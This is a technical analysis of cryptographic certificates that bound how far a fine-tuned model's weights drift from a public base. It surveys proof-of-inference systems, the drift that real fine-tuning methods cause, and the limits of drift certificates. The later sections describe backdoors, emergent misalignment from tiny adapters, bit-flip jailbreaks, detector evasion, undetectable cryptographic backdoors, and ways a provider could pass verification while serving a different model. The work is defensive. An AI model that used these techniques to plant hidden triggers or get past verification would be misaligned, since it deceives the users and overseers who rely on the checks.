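| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s on one H100, in batches of 24 | yes |

The rows measure slightly different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text, while a Sable proof covers every token of a reply. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so the firm couldn't use it as it stands. Even so, the newer figures show that proving selected answers from a large model is realistic.

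The bank can wait until it has a batch of answers, pick ten at random, and ask the firm to prove only those. If the firm used other weights for 20% of the batch, there is a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance that at least one of the ten exposes it. This works only if the firm doesn't know in advance which answers the bank will pick and each answer can be reproduced, including any random choices of tokens.

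### One model, two commitments

The drift proof and the proof of inference need to refer to the same commitment, which is difficult in practice. The norm and rank proofs rely on a field of about $2^{255}$ elements, but Sable uses a 31-bit prime and FlashProve a 64-bit one, and both use hash-based commitments. A firm that combined either system with a drift proof would have two commitments to its weights and would have to prove that they match. Liang and colleagues' system is slower, but a drift proof can use its elliptic-curve commitments directly.

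The weights may not match either. Fast proofs of inference work on whole numbers, so they prove the answers of an integer version of the model. Sable's conversion multiplies the weights by a random rotation and rounds them to 8 bits. Applying the same rotation to the base preserves the norm and rank of the drift, but it spreads a change to 100 weights over many others. Rounding then usually destroys the low rank as well. The firm would need to prove that the original weights meet the drift limit and that it converted them correctly.

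The provider would also have to serve the integer version, or the proofs wouldn't match its answers. In Solberg's test on ordinary text, the integer model and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. On two standard benchmarks, integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals, so the loss of quality may be acceptable.

### Checking only part of the computation

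*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), describes a check that takes much less computation. The provider computes the answer and commits to all the intermediate values in a hash tree. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from one output back to the input. The provider opens the value, inputs and weights of each neuron on the path, and the verifier redoes the calculation. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof with an older system, zkLLM. The opened values and weights come to about 3.4 MB.

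This speed makes the check less secure. If a cheating provider alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a single path has at most a 1/4,096 chance of finding it, and the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance. Anchuri and colleagues therefore concentrate on a provider that runs a different model. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model and found measurable differences in every layer. That is encouraging for fine-tuned models, but the two versions' weight matrices differed by about 5% of their norm on average. The LoRA update that Sandha and colleagues measured changed the weights by less than 0.01% of their norm, and ordinary rounding errors might hide a change that small.

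The check also reveals weights. Each path exposes thousands of them per layer, and since the base model is public, the bank could subtract the base weights to recover part of the drift.

Song's design also uses sampling, but keeps the weights hidden. The provider serves its normal floating-point model and records the intermediate values. Afterwards it proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, $k$ samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. At σ = 0.5 and $k$ = 105, this is $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that privately tries $2^{64}$ times to get samples that miss the bad work succeeds with probability about $2^{-41}$.

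These odds apply only above the threshold. At the default setting, a provider could generate just under half of the tokens in every answer with other weights and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the work. This may be enough for a bank that wants to rule out a cheap substitute model, but it would not be if the danger were a few altered words in an important answer.

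### When only the adapter is secret

If the firm keeps its adapter separate from a public base, most of the model has nothing to hide. ZKLoRA, a 2025 protocol by Roy, Potash and Villagra, makes use of this. One party runs the base model and sends the intermediate values at each adapted layer to the adapter's owner. The owner applies the secret matrices, returns the result, and proves that it used the committed adapter. The proof therefore has to cover only the adapter's two thin matrices. (Despite its name, the protocol is unrelated to the zkLoRA of Liao and colleagues, which proves the training.)

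This arrangement can leak the adapter through the values that the two parties exchange. If the owner returns the adapter's outputs unmasked, the other party knows both the input and the output of a linear map. After 4,096 independent inputs, which a single long document could supply, it can solve for the product $AB$, however well the proof hides it. Unless the parties mask the values, the protocol therefore suits a short trial of an adapter better than a permanent service.

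### Attestation by secure hardware

Hardware can replace the proof of inference. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of what it loaded, with a key traceable to the manufacturer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that NVIDIA offers this on several server GPUs, with a modest loss of speed. The protected program could load the weights and the other files, recompute the certificate's root, and sign it together with each answer. The firm could then serve its normal floating-point model without an integer version or a proof for each answer.

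In return, the bank has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. Gong and colleagues list a series of attacks that extracted secrets from such environments through side effects like timing. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to other AI chips such as Google's TPUs. The method gives a bank that already trusts the chip maker a fast and complete link to the served model, but it is poorly suited to a public certificate that anyone should be able to check years later.

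### Valid proofs for a hollow model

Even a valid proof for every answer doesn't show that the provider is running a model of the advertised size. A proof of inference shows that the declared architecture and the committed weights would produce the answer, but not how the provider computed it. Gong and colleagues point out that a provider can declare a large model and choose its weights so that much of it is redundant and a smaller model gives exactly the same answers. The provider can then serve the smaller model and run the large one only when it has to produce a proof.

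They tested this with a 6-layer model that they declared as having 12 layers and twice the width. Its answers and serving costs were still those of the small model. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. The proofs were the same size in both cases and took about the same time to make. The claim that the proofs establish is true, so the cryptography isn't broken.

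Gong and colleagues leave out services whose weights are public or tied to a known reference model. A drift certificate creates such a tie, so it should rule out their constructions if the policy is tight. The base fixes the number of layers and the size of every matrix. To zero out a matrix, the drift has to cancel its weights, so it must have the same norm as the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with typical weights of 0.02, this norm is about 82, far above a limit of 3 even with a slack factor of 4.4. A rank-8 drift can't cancel a matrix of full rank, and neither can changing 100 weights.

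In LLaMA-type models, a firm could disable a layer of about 200 million weights by setting 8,192 of them to zero. These weights form two normalisation vectors of 4,096 numbers, each of which scales the input to one half of the layer. If a vector is all zeros, its half outputs zero and the model passes its data on unchanged. A rank limit can't prevent this because no vector has a rank above 1. The policy should therefore freeze these vectors or limit the norm of any change to a small fraction of the vector's own norm. The large matrices also need a norm limit as well as a rank limit. Otherwise, an enormous rank-1 change could, for example, make an attention layer attend almost entirely to one position, and the firm could then skip most of that layer's work.

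Closeness to the base also guarantees little if the base itself has redundant layers. The maker of a secret base could have added such layers deliberately, and every model within a small distance of it would then have layers that are nearly as redundant. This is unlikely with a well-known public model that many people have tested.

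## Do real fine-tuning methods stay within the drift classes?

A policy should be loose enough for an honest firm to get a certificate but tight enough to be meaningful. This is easy with LoRA, because an adapter kept separate meets a rank limit exactly. Reinforcement learning meets a very tight norm limit but changes too many weights for a useful sparsity limit. Full supervised fine-tuning meets only loose norm limits. An honest firm also needs less safety margin than Shang and Chen's April version recommends, provided it first measures how much drift its own training recipe causes.

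### LoRA and its variants

In the revision's GPT-2 test, Shang and colleagues found that every attention matrix with a rank-8 adapter had a drift of rank exactly 8, and all of them failed a limit of 4. Trained adapters therefore use their full rank, and the right limit is the adapter's own rank. The April version suggests setting the limit at or slightly above that rank, or at double the rank if the training method is unknown.

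Plain LoRA doesn't need a margin, because its drift can't exceed the adapter's rank in any training run. Doubling the limit to 16 makes cheating easier, because it leaves room in each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for a second complete adapter, with 65,536 more numbers that the firm can choose. If the unknown method turns out to be full fine-tuning, a limit of 16 is hundreds of times too low.

Doubling the rank limit is correct for PiSSA, a variant that splits $W_0$ into a rank-$r$ product $A_0B_0$, which holds the strongest part of the matrix, and a remainder. PiSSA freezes the remainder and trains the product, so the drift is $AB - A_0B_0$, which can have rank $2r$. DoRA, a variant that also rescales each column of the matrix, doesn't fit a rank limit, because rescaling the columns by different factors usually produces a drift of full rank.

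QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit copy of the base. The two sides should take that copy as $W_0$. Measured from the original 16-bit file, the drift would include the rounding error of every weight, which for 4-bit formats is roughly a tenth of the weights' norm. The adapter can be hundreds of times smaller than that. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a relative change of about 0.015% after 100 steps of reinforcement learning with LoRA on a 4-bit model of 32 billion weights. (The table prints 0.000145% for the whole model, but 0.000146 without a percent sign for the feed-forward layers, so the percent sign is probably a mistake.)

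### Full supervised fine-tuning

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The weights were 32-bit numbers, and at most one in 100,000 kept its old value, so a sparsity limit would not work for this kind of fine-tuning.

The drifts do not fit within a low rank limit either. Altaf computed the singular values of each drift, which measure the strength of its independent directions. In the Qwen model, 97% of the directions were at least 1% as strong as the strongest one, and the strongest 54% accounted for 90% of the squared norm. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 54% would be about 2,200 directions. The April version says ordinary fine-tuning has "low effective rank", which is true only relative to random noise. The strongest direction held 4.2%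 of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% in a random matrix.

A firm could reduce a finished update to its strongest directions before committing to it. Altaf tried this on the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Keeping roughly the strongest eighth of the directions lowered accuracy on 300 school maths problems by 4.2 points. For an update with 4,096 directions, keeping an eighth would still give a rank of 512, far above the usual LoRA ranks of 4 to 32.

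These figures describe what full fine-tuning does, so they don't show what the task requires. A firm that wants a rank certificate should train with LoRA from the start, which finds a different kind of solution than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found in 2025 that LoRA gives the weights strong new directions that full fine-tuning doesn't, according to Altaf.

The remaining drift class limits the norm of the weight change. In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Altaf found changes of 1% to 13% of the weights' norm. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured 15% to 16% for the supervised stages of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the last section, whose norm is about 82, an honest firm would therefore need a limit of roughly 1 to 13. The April version's experiments used a limit of 0.05. Long further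 training on code or maths, as in Qwen's specialist models, changes the weights by about their whole norm, which is more than any useful limit would allow.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, but the rank of the updates was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

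This result suits a sparsity limit less well than it appears to, because Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, while a sparsity proof requires exact equality. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the share of changed weights in one model, Eurus-7b-kto, rises from 4% to 28%, so a firm that had set its limit at 4% would exceed it by a factor of seven.

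Most of the sparsity also comes from the number format. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the optimizer moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different bfloat16 value, which takes around 20 steps in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) points out that the update can be nearly dense in 32-bit numbers. In that case, a firm that serves a 32-bit copy would have changed almost every weight.

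Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity mainly to training data that resembles what the model already produces. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged with such data and about 7% with other data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept part of both explanations. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, but runs with different data and algorithms still tended to change the same weights, so rounding can't fully explain the pattern. For setting a limit, the cause matters less than how widely the share of weights changed varies, even within one method. That share also grows during training, as *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports for a series of checkpoints. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, it ranges from 8% to 64%, and the highest figures come from a model trained for over 3,000 steps.

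The table gives typical measurements. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Training | Model | Drift as a share of the weights' norm | Weights changed | Share of highest possible rank | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Olmo-3 7B | 15–16% | – | – | Shiromani |
| Supervised | OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% | – | 94% | Altaf |
| Supervised | Klear-Reasoner 8B | – | 99.4% | – | Zhu and colleagues |
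| DPO | OLMo 2 1B | 0.085% | 52% | 91% | Shiromani; Altaf (rank) |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | – | 24% | 99.8% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Olmo-3 7B | 0.06–0.15% | – | – | Shiromani |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeekMath 7B | – | 32% | 99.4% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3 30B | – | 8% | – | Zhu and colleagues |

Altaf's rank figures leave out directions less than 1% as strong as the strongest, so they are lower than an exact count would be. Some of the counted directions may be rounding noise. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2, only 13% of the directions were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce. Rounding noise still counts toward the rank in a rank proof, so the firm would fail it anyway.

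### What a sparsity limit of 20% would mean

Suppose reinforcement learning changes 20% of a model with 7 billion weights, so $k$ is 1.4 billion. In the revision's tests, a sparse proof takes 15 KB for 100 changes and 30 KB for 200, or 150 bytes per change. At that rate the proof would be 210 GB, which is 15 times the size of the model.

Listing the changes with Setty's Spark method doesn't help either, because it requires about seven committed numbers per change, or 9.8 billion in this case. Once more than a seventh of the weights have changed, the prover can commit to fewer numbers by marking every weight in the model. The prover then gains nothing from the sparsity, and the bank would learn only that the firm had changed at most 1.4 billion weights.

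A norm limit is much more informative here. For the matrix with norm 82, changes of 0.06% to 0.15% correspond to a drift of about 0.05 to 0.12, around a hundredth of what supervised fine-tuning needs. The gap is smaller in other comparisons. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that supervised training changed two Qwen models 2.4 and 6.9 times as much as reinforcement learning did from the same starting points.

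LoRA is the other good option. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines, found that even rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues cite this result and find it plausible, "at least in the short run", because full fine-tuning updates are small and barely change the strongest directions of the base weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning updates have more of their norm in a single direction than supervised updates do. A firm that plans to use reinforcement learning can therefore probably agree to a rank limit of 8 or less without losing much quality.

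### Prefix tuning, prompt tuning and direct edits

Both versions of Shang and Chen's paper describe prefix tuning as sparse drift, but prefix tuning adds new vectors without changing any existing weights. The right policy is to freeze every block of the base model and name the new vectors as a separate block of fixed size.

The April version's formula, which gives 81,920 weights for 20 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, is also far too low. Prefix tuning adds two vectors per token in each layer. In a model with 32 layers, that makes

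$$20 \times 32 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \approx 5.2 \text{ million}$$

numbers, 64 times as many. The formula does fit prompt tuning, which adds vectors only at the input, though a limit of 20 changed rows in the embedding matrix is tighter.

Direct editing changes particular facts in a model without ordinary training. ROME, a 2022 method, adds a rank-1 matrix to one feed-forward matrix. An honest firm would need a rank limit of 1 on that matrix, with everything else frozen. A limit of 100 changed weights would reject the edit, because adding a rank-1 matrix usually changes every weight. ROME's successor MEMIT makes many edits at once across several layers, and the rank of each layer's drift can be as high as the number of edits. With 10,000 edits, a rank limit on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would rule nothing out, so the firm would need a norm limit. To stay within a low rank limit, the firm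 also has to avoid rounding the edited matrix, as with LoRA, because rounding would usually destroy the drift's low rank.

Few popular methods therefore belong in the sparse class, which suits firms that retrain a few named layers, add words to the vocabulary, or adjust individual weights by hand.

### How much margin does an honest firm need?

For norm limits, the April version recommends two to three times the norm seen in legitimate updates. Shiromani's experiments show how much the norm varies between honest runs. Shiromani repeated the published DPO recipe of OLMo 2 1B twice from the same starting point, with the training data in a different order each time. The relative norms of the two repeats and the original release were

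$$0.08594\%, \quad 0.08547\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.08520\%$$

The standard deviation is only 0.44% of the mean. Three runs are very few, but statistics can allow for that. If the norms are normally distributed, a limit that a fourth run would exceed one time in a thousand is

$$\bar{x} + 22.3\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.0952\%$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation and 22.3 is the value from Student's t distribution for three measurements. This limit is 11% above the mean. With a limit of twice the mean, an honest failure would be practically impossible.

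The wider margin mostly benefits a cheat. Suppose that the honest update has norm $N$ and the firm adds an unrelated change to it. The squared norms then add up, so with a limit of $cN$ and a slack factor of $s$, the extra change can have a norm of up to

$$N\sqrt{(cs)^2 - 1}$$

The table gives this allowance as a multiple of the honest update, for an exact proof, the improved test with 256 projections, and the published test with 40.

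| Norm limit | Exact proof | 256 projections (slack 2.3) | Published test (slack at least 4.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 times the usual norm | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| 3 times | 2.8 | 6.8 | 13.2 |

The margins are worse for supervised fine-tuning because the usual drift is already large. When the usual drift is 15% of the weights' norm, a limit of three times that is 45%. With a slack factor of 2.3, the proof can't rule out a drift of 103%, which is enough to replace the whole matrix with zeros.

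But even a threefold margin may not be enough if the recipe changes. Many training programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates can accumulate. Shiromani found that training Qwen2.5-0.5B without this copy leaves 99% of its weights unchanged at a learning rate of 0.0000005. The same recipe moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far with the copy as without it, at that rate and at one ten times higher. A firm that measured its drift without the copy and later switched it on could exceed the limit many times over without cheating.

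The April version also suggests estimating the norm from the learning rate and the number of steps, but this works poorly, and measuring the norm is much safer. The OLMo 2 recipe has 2,955 steps with a learning rate that peaks at 0.0000025 and then falls steadily. If the optimizer moved each weight by the full learning rate at every step, weights of typical size 0.02 would change by about 18% if every step went in the same direction and by about 0.4% if the directions were random. The measured change was 0.085%.

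### Setting the limits by measurement

The April version advises firms to run the intended training several times and set limits that comfortably cover the results. A more exact procedure would be:

1. Agree on the base file and the training recipe, including the number formats, the learning rate, the number of steps and the kind of data.
2. Run the recipe several times with different random seeds and different samples of data.
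3. Convert the results to the format that the firm will serve, and measure the norm, the rank and the number of changed weights for every block.
4. Choose the drift class that restricts each block most, and freeze every block that the recipe leaves alone.
5. Set the norm limits from the mean and spread of the measurements, with as little margin for the proof's own slack as possible.
6. Test the limits on a further run that played no part in setting them.

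The first step can go wrong even with public models. Altaf found that the weights of the supervised version of OLMo 2 1B differ from the main published file of its base model as much as the weights of two unrelated models differ from each other. The actual base was almost certainly a checkpoint in a separate branch, which closely matches the supervised version. An honest firm that used the main file as $W_0$ would fail every policy.

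Suppose a firm plans to use the OLMo 2 recipe on a model with 225 matrices. It uses an exact norm proof, so it needs no allowance for slack. The three measured norms give a limit of 0.0952% for the whole model, which the firm can prove with one range proof on the sum of the squared norms. This limit alone would let the firm put all its unused allowance into one matrix. If all matrices usually drift equally, each has a norm one fifteenth of the total, and that one matrix could move by more than seven times its usual amount. The policy should therefore also limit each matrix to, say, twice its usual norm. This margin is wider than the one for the whole model because single matrices probably vary more between runs than the total does.

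These limits should differ between matrices. In the revision's GPT-2 test, the matrices under a norm limit drifted by 0.3 to 2.9, but the policy set the same limit of 3 for all of them. The matrix that drifted least could therefore have moved ten times as far and still passed.

For this recipe, a rank limit would reject every honest run, because the drift has nearly full rank. A sparsity limit would be easy to set but would add little protection. The two repeats changed 52.2% and 52.1% of the weights after Shiromani rounded them to bfloat16, and the original release changed 52.1%. An honest firm would therefore pass a limit of 53%, but that limit would leave more than half of the weights open to change. The policy can be stricter with the normalisation vectors. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly ever changes them, so freezing them would have little effect on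 the firm's training.

The firm shouldn't be the only one to make these measurements. It could inflate the reference norms by using a higher learning rate or a longer run, which would let its real model drift further from the base. The bank can prevent this by having an independent lab repeat the runs on similar public data, and by fixing the policy before the firm starts its real training.

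## What does limited drift say about how the model behaves?

The bank cares more about the model's answers than its weights. It wants to know, for example, that fine-tuning hasn't made the model hostile to customers or planted a hidden trigger, and a drift certificate is weak evidence of this. Researchers have changed behaviour drastically with updates that would pass a rank limit of 1 or a sparsity limit of 100, and the known bounds that link weights to outputs are far too loose to help. A limit still rules out some changes, and it is most useful alongside a test of the committed model on data that the firm could not have seen.

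### The argument for limits as a safeguard

In the April version, Shang and Chen argue that ordinary fine-tuning makes small, low-rank or sparse changes, but that planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on) or removing safety training usually takes "coordinated changes across multiple layers" or large changes to particular weights. An attacker, they say, must therefore either keep the changes within the limit, which weakens the attack, or exceed the limit and fail the proof. They accept that an attacker who stays within the limit can still do harm. In the revision with Yu, they drop this argument and simply recommend behavioural tests as a complement to the proof.

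The April experiments don't test the argument. Their cases include backdoors in attention heads, but the reported results cover only changes that break a limit, and none measures behaviour. Coordination across layers wouldn't be an obstacle, because a typical LoRA policy allows a rank-8 change in every attention matrix at once.

The April version cites *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* (Jain et al., 2024) for the argument, but the study is evidence against it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* found that safety training changes the weights only minimally. Since distance is the same in both directions, undoing that training needs a change no larger than the training made. The DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, for example, moved the weights by about 0.085% of their norm. If a model got its safety training in a stage like that, a norm limit that lets an honest firm run another such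 stage also allows a change large enough to reverse the first.

### Small changes with large effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with hidden security flaws. The models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced this result on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using risky financial advice as training data. A rank-1 adapter on one of that model's feed-forward matrices has 18,944 numbers, or about one for every 780,000 weights in the model.

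Rao and colleagues also found that the effect was brittle. At first, training on a few dozen examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, but they could misalign the model again once they had matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. This brittleness is a good reason to be cautious about generalizing from emergent misalignment to language models as a whole. It is less reassuring for the bank, because a malicious firm chooses its own training data and can keep trying until an update works.

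A tighter rank limit can coincide with worse behaviour. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code with adapters of different ranks. They then asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code, sampled 800 answers, and had another language model judge them. Because many answers consisted of code, they also computed the share of prose answers that were misaligned. The last row comes from a separate comparison with full fine-tuning on the same data.

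| Fine-tuning | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| All weights | 0.3% | – |

With 800 answers, the sampling error is about one percentage point at rank 1, too small to explain the trend. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it relies instead on a general "bad character" that the model already contains. They also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, and concluded that the update's rank structure, rather than its norm, explained the difference.

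The pattern doesn't always hold. Models of 7 and 14 billion weights trained on the same code gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank. The 32-billion-weight model gave about 22% misaligned answers after full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. The data therefore matters at least as much as the rank, and a drift proof doesn't restrict the data.

Small updates can also improve a model's abilities. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. They trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). These numbers control a low-rank adapter, so training them changes many more than 13 of the model's weights. By comparison, a rank-1 limit on the change to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix lets the firm choose 8,192 numbers.

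Sparsity limits have the same weakness. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues found that setting one particular weight to zero can destroy a model's ability to produce sensible text, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) about a thousandfold. The bank would notice such damage at once, so a malicious firm would have little use for it. The attack in *PrisonBreak* (2024), by Coalson and colleagues, is more worrying because it makes a model comply with harmful requests. Flipping fewer than 25 well-chosen bits was enough in every model they tested, and 5 were enough in some. Each flip changes one weight, so all these attacks would pass a limit of 100 changed weights.

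Backdoors fit into ordinary adapters too. In *PEFTGuard* (2025), which the April version also cites, Sun and colleagues assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a detector that told them apart almost perfectly in most tests. A firm could in principle prove in zero knowledge that its committed adapter passes such a detector, which would be more informative than a rank limit. But an attacker who knows the detector can train an adapter to evade it.

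### Why so little is enough

In many of these cases the base model can probably already produce the new behaviour, and the update only has to switch it on. Drake and Eberstadt found signs of this in the activations (internal values) of a model that had not yet been trained for chat. A simple classifier applied to those activations ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time. A drift limit restricts how much new information the firm can add to the model, but switching on an existing behaviour takes very little information.

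If researchers can identify a direction $u$ that corresponds to misalignment, the policy could forbid the update from writing along it by requiring $u^T\Delta = 0$. This condition is linear and easy to prove with a random-point check.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment much like this, with a low-rank adapter on the matrices through which updates most directly affect behaviour. The rate of broad misalignment was 26.7% without any restriction and 26.6% when the experimenters stopped the weight update from moving along the forbidden direction. Removing the same direction from the activations throughout training reduced misalignment to 0.0%, although those runs used adapters on more kinds of matrix, so the comparison isn't exact. The weight restriction likely failed because an update can write along other directions, which later layers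 then convert into the forbidden one. A drift proof covers only the weights, so it could enforce that restriction but not the removal of the direction from the activations.

Interfering with the direction can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from it during training on harmful medical advice, the misaligned share rose from about 24% to about 50%. A related method reduced misalignment when the training data was insecure code, so the right rule depends on training data that the bank can't see.

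The geometry of low-rank changes also suits a backdoor. Take the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with norm 82, and an input of norm 64, which the matrix typically turns into an output of norm about 82. A rank-1 drift of norm 3 has the form $3uv^T$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. For an input $x$, it changes the output by

$$\|3uv^Tx\| = 3\,|v^Tx|$$

For a typical input, $|v^Tx|$ is about 1, so the output changes by 3, or 4%. For an input exactly along $v$, $|v^Tx|$ is 64, so the output changes by 192, more than twice its normal size. A trigger phrase is unlikely to line up with $v$ perfectly, but even partial alignment gives it a far larger effect than ordinary text. Tightening the norm limit to 0.1, which is in the range of honest reinforcement learning, reduces the largest possible change to 6.4, or 8% of the layer's normal output.

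### From weights to outputs

To turn such a calculation into a guarantee for the whole model, the bank would need to know how much the later layers can magnify a change. The revision by Shang and colleagues states the link as

$$\|f(x; W^*) - f(x; W_0)\| \le L\varepsilon$$

where $f(x; W)$ is the model's output for input $x$ and ε is the norm limit. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which a change in the weights can change the output. The revision says that this bound "can be conservative", which is a considerable understatement for a deep model.

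Consider a chain of $d$ layers that each multiply by a matrix, and change only the first matrix by Δ. The output then changes by $W_d \cdots W_2\,\Delta x$, whose size is at most

$$\|W_d\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2 \,\|\Delta\|_F\, \|x\|$$

Here $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm of $W$. If each of 31 later layers can double a vector, the product is $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to its input. If the added part can multiply a difference by at most 0.5, the whole layer can multiply it by at most 1.5, and 31 layers by about 290,000. With a drift of 0.1 and an input of norm 64, the bound on the output change is about 1.8 million. The scores from which a model picks its next token usually differ by a few tens at most, so this bound doesn't rule out any change in which token it picks.

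The bound assumes the worst case in every layer at once. Real changes are much smaller because a vector that one layer stretches most rarely comes out pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

Attention adds a further problem, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021. The normalisation layers in a transformer keep the inputs bounded, so a finite constant can exist, but it may be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), Newhouse and colleagues trained models to keep this constant low, but to match the accuracy of an ordinary small language model they had to accept an upper bound of $10^{264}$. That bound is for changes to the input, but the bound for changes to the weights contains the same kind of product across layers. With a constant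 that large, ε would have to be around $10^{-264}$ for the inequality to give a meaningful guarantee, while a fixed-point encoding with a scale of $2^{32}$ can't represent a change smaller than about $10^{-10}$.

### Large drift, same behaviour

A large drift doesn't imply a change in behaviour either. Take a tiny network with two neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0, x) + 5\max(0, 2x)$$

The weights into the neurons are (1, 2) and the weights out of them are (3, 5). If the firm swaps the neurons, these become (2, 1) and (5, 3). All four weights change, but the sum is the same for every $x$. Multiplying the weight into one neuron by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 also leaves the function unchanged.

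A language model's feed-forward layers allow the same reordering. If a matrix has norm 82 and unrelated rows, shuffling the rows produces a drift of about $82\sqrt{2} \approx 116$, as much as replacing it with an unrelated matrix of the same norm. But if the firm also reorders the columns of the next matrix to match, the model gives the same answers apart from rounding.

An honest firm could fail a proof this way if its compression software reorders or rescales neurons. The firm can fix this by restoring the base model's order and scale before it commits to the weights. Alternatively, the policy could allow any reordering and have the firm prove that its weights are close to some reordered copy of the base. Permutation proofs are standard in zero-knowledge systems, but adding one would complicate the certificate to handle a rare case.

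### Backdoors that nobody can find

There are theoretical limits to how well the bank can find backdoors that a cap on drift doesn't exclude, whether by testing the model or by having a trusted expert inspect its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes a backdoor based on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, so no feasible number of test questions will reveal the backdoor.

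An expert who can read the weights might still notice the signature check. For certain simple learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide a backdoor from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. The attacker draws the model's initial random numbers from a slightly altered distribution. Distinguishing this distribution from the unaltered one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to transformers, using cryptographic circuits to build backdoors. Even a defender with the full weights can't feasibly work out what triggers them.

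These results don't show that such a backdoor fits within every drift class. The backdoor needs extra computation to check signatures, and if the certificate fixes the architecture, the firm has to build that check by changing existing weights. It can't hide anything in a frozen layer. A rank-8 limit on every attention matrix still leaves millions of adjustable parameters, so the parameter count alone doesn't rule out a backdoor, but the theorem doesn't prove that one is possible under that limit.

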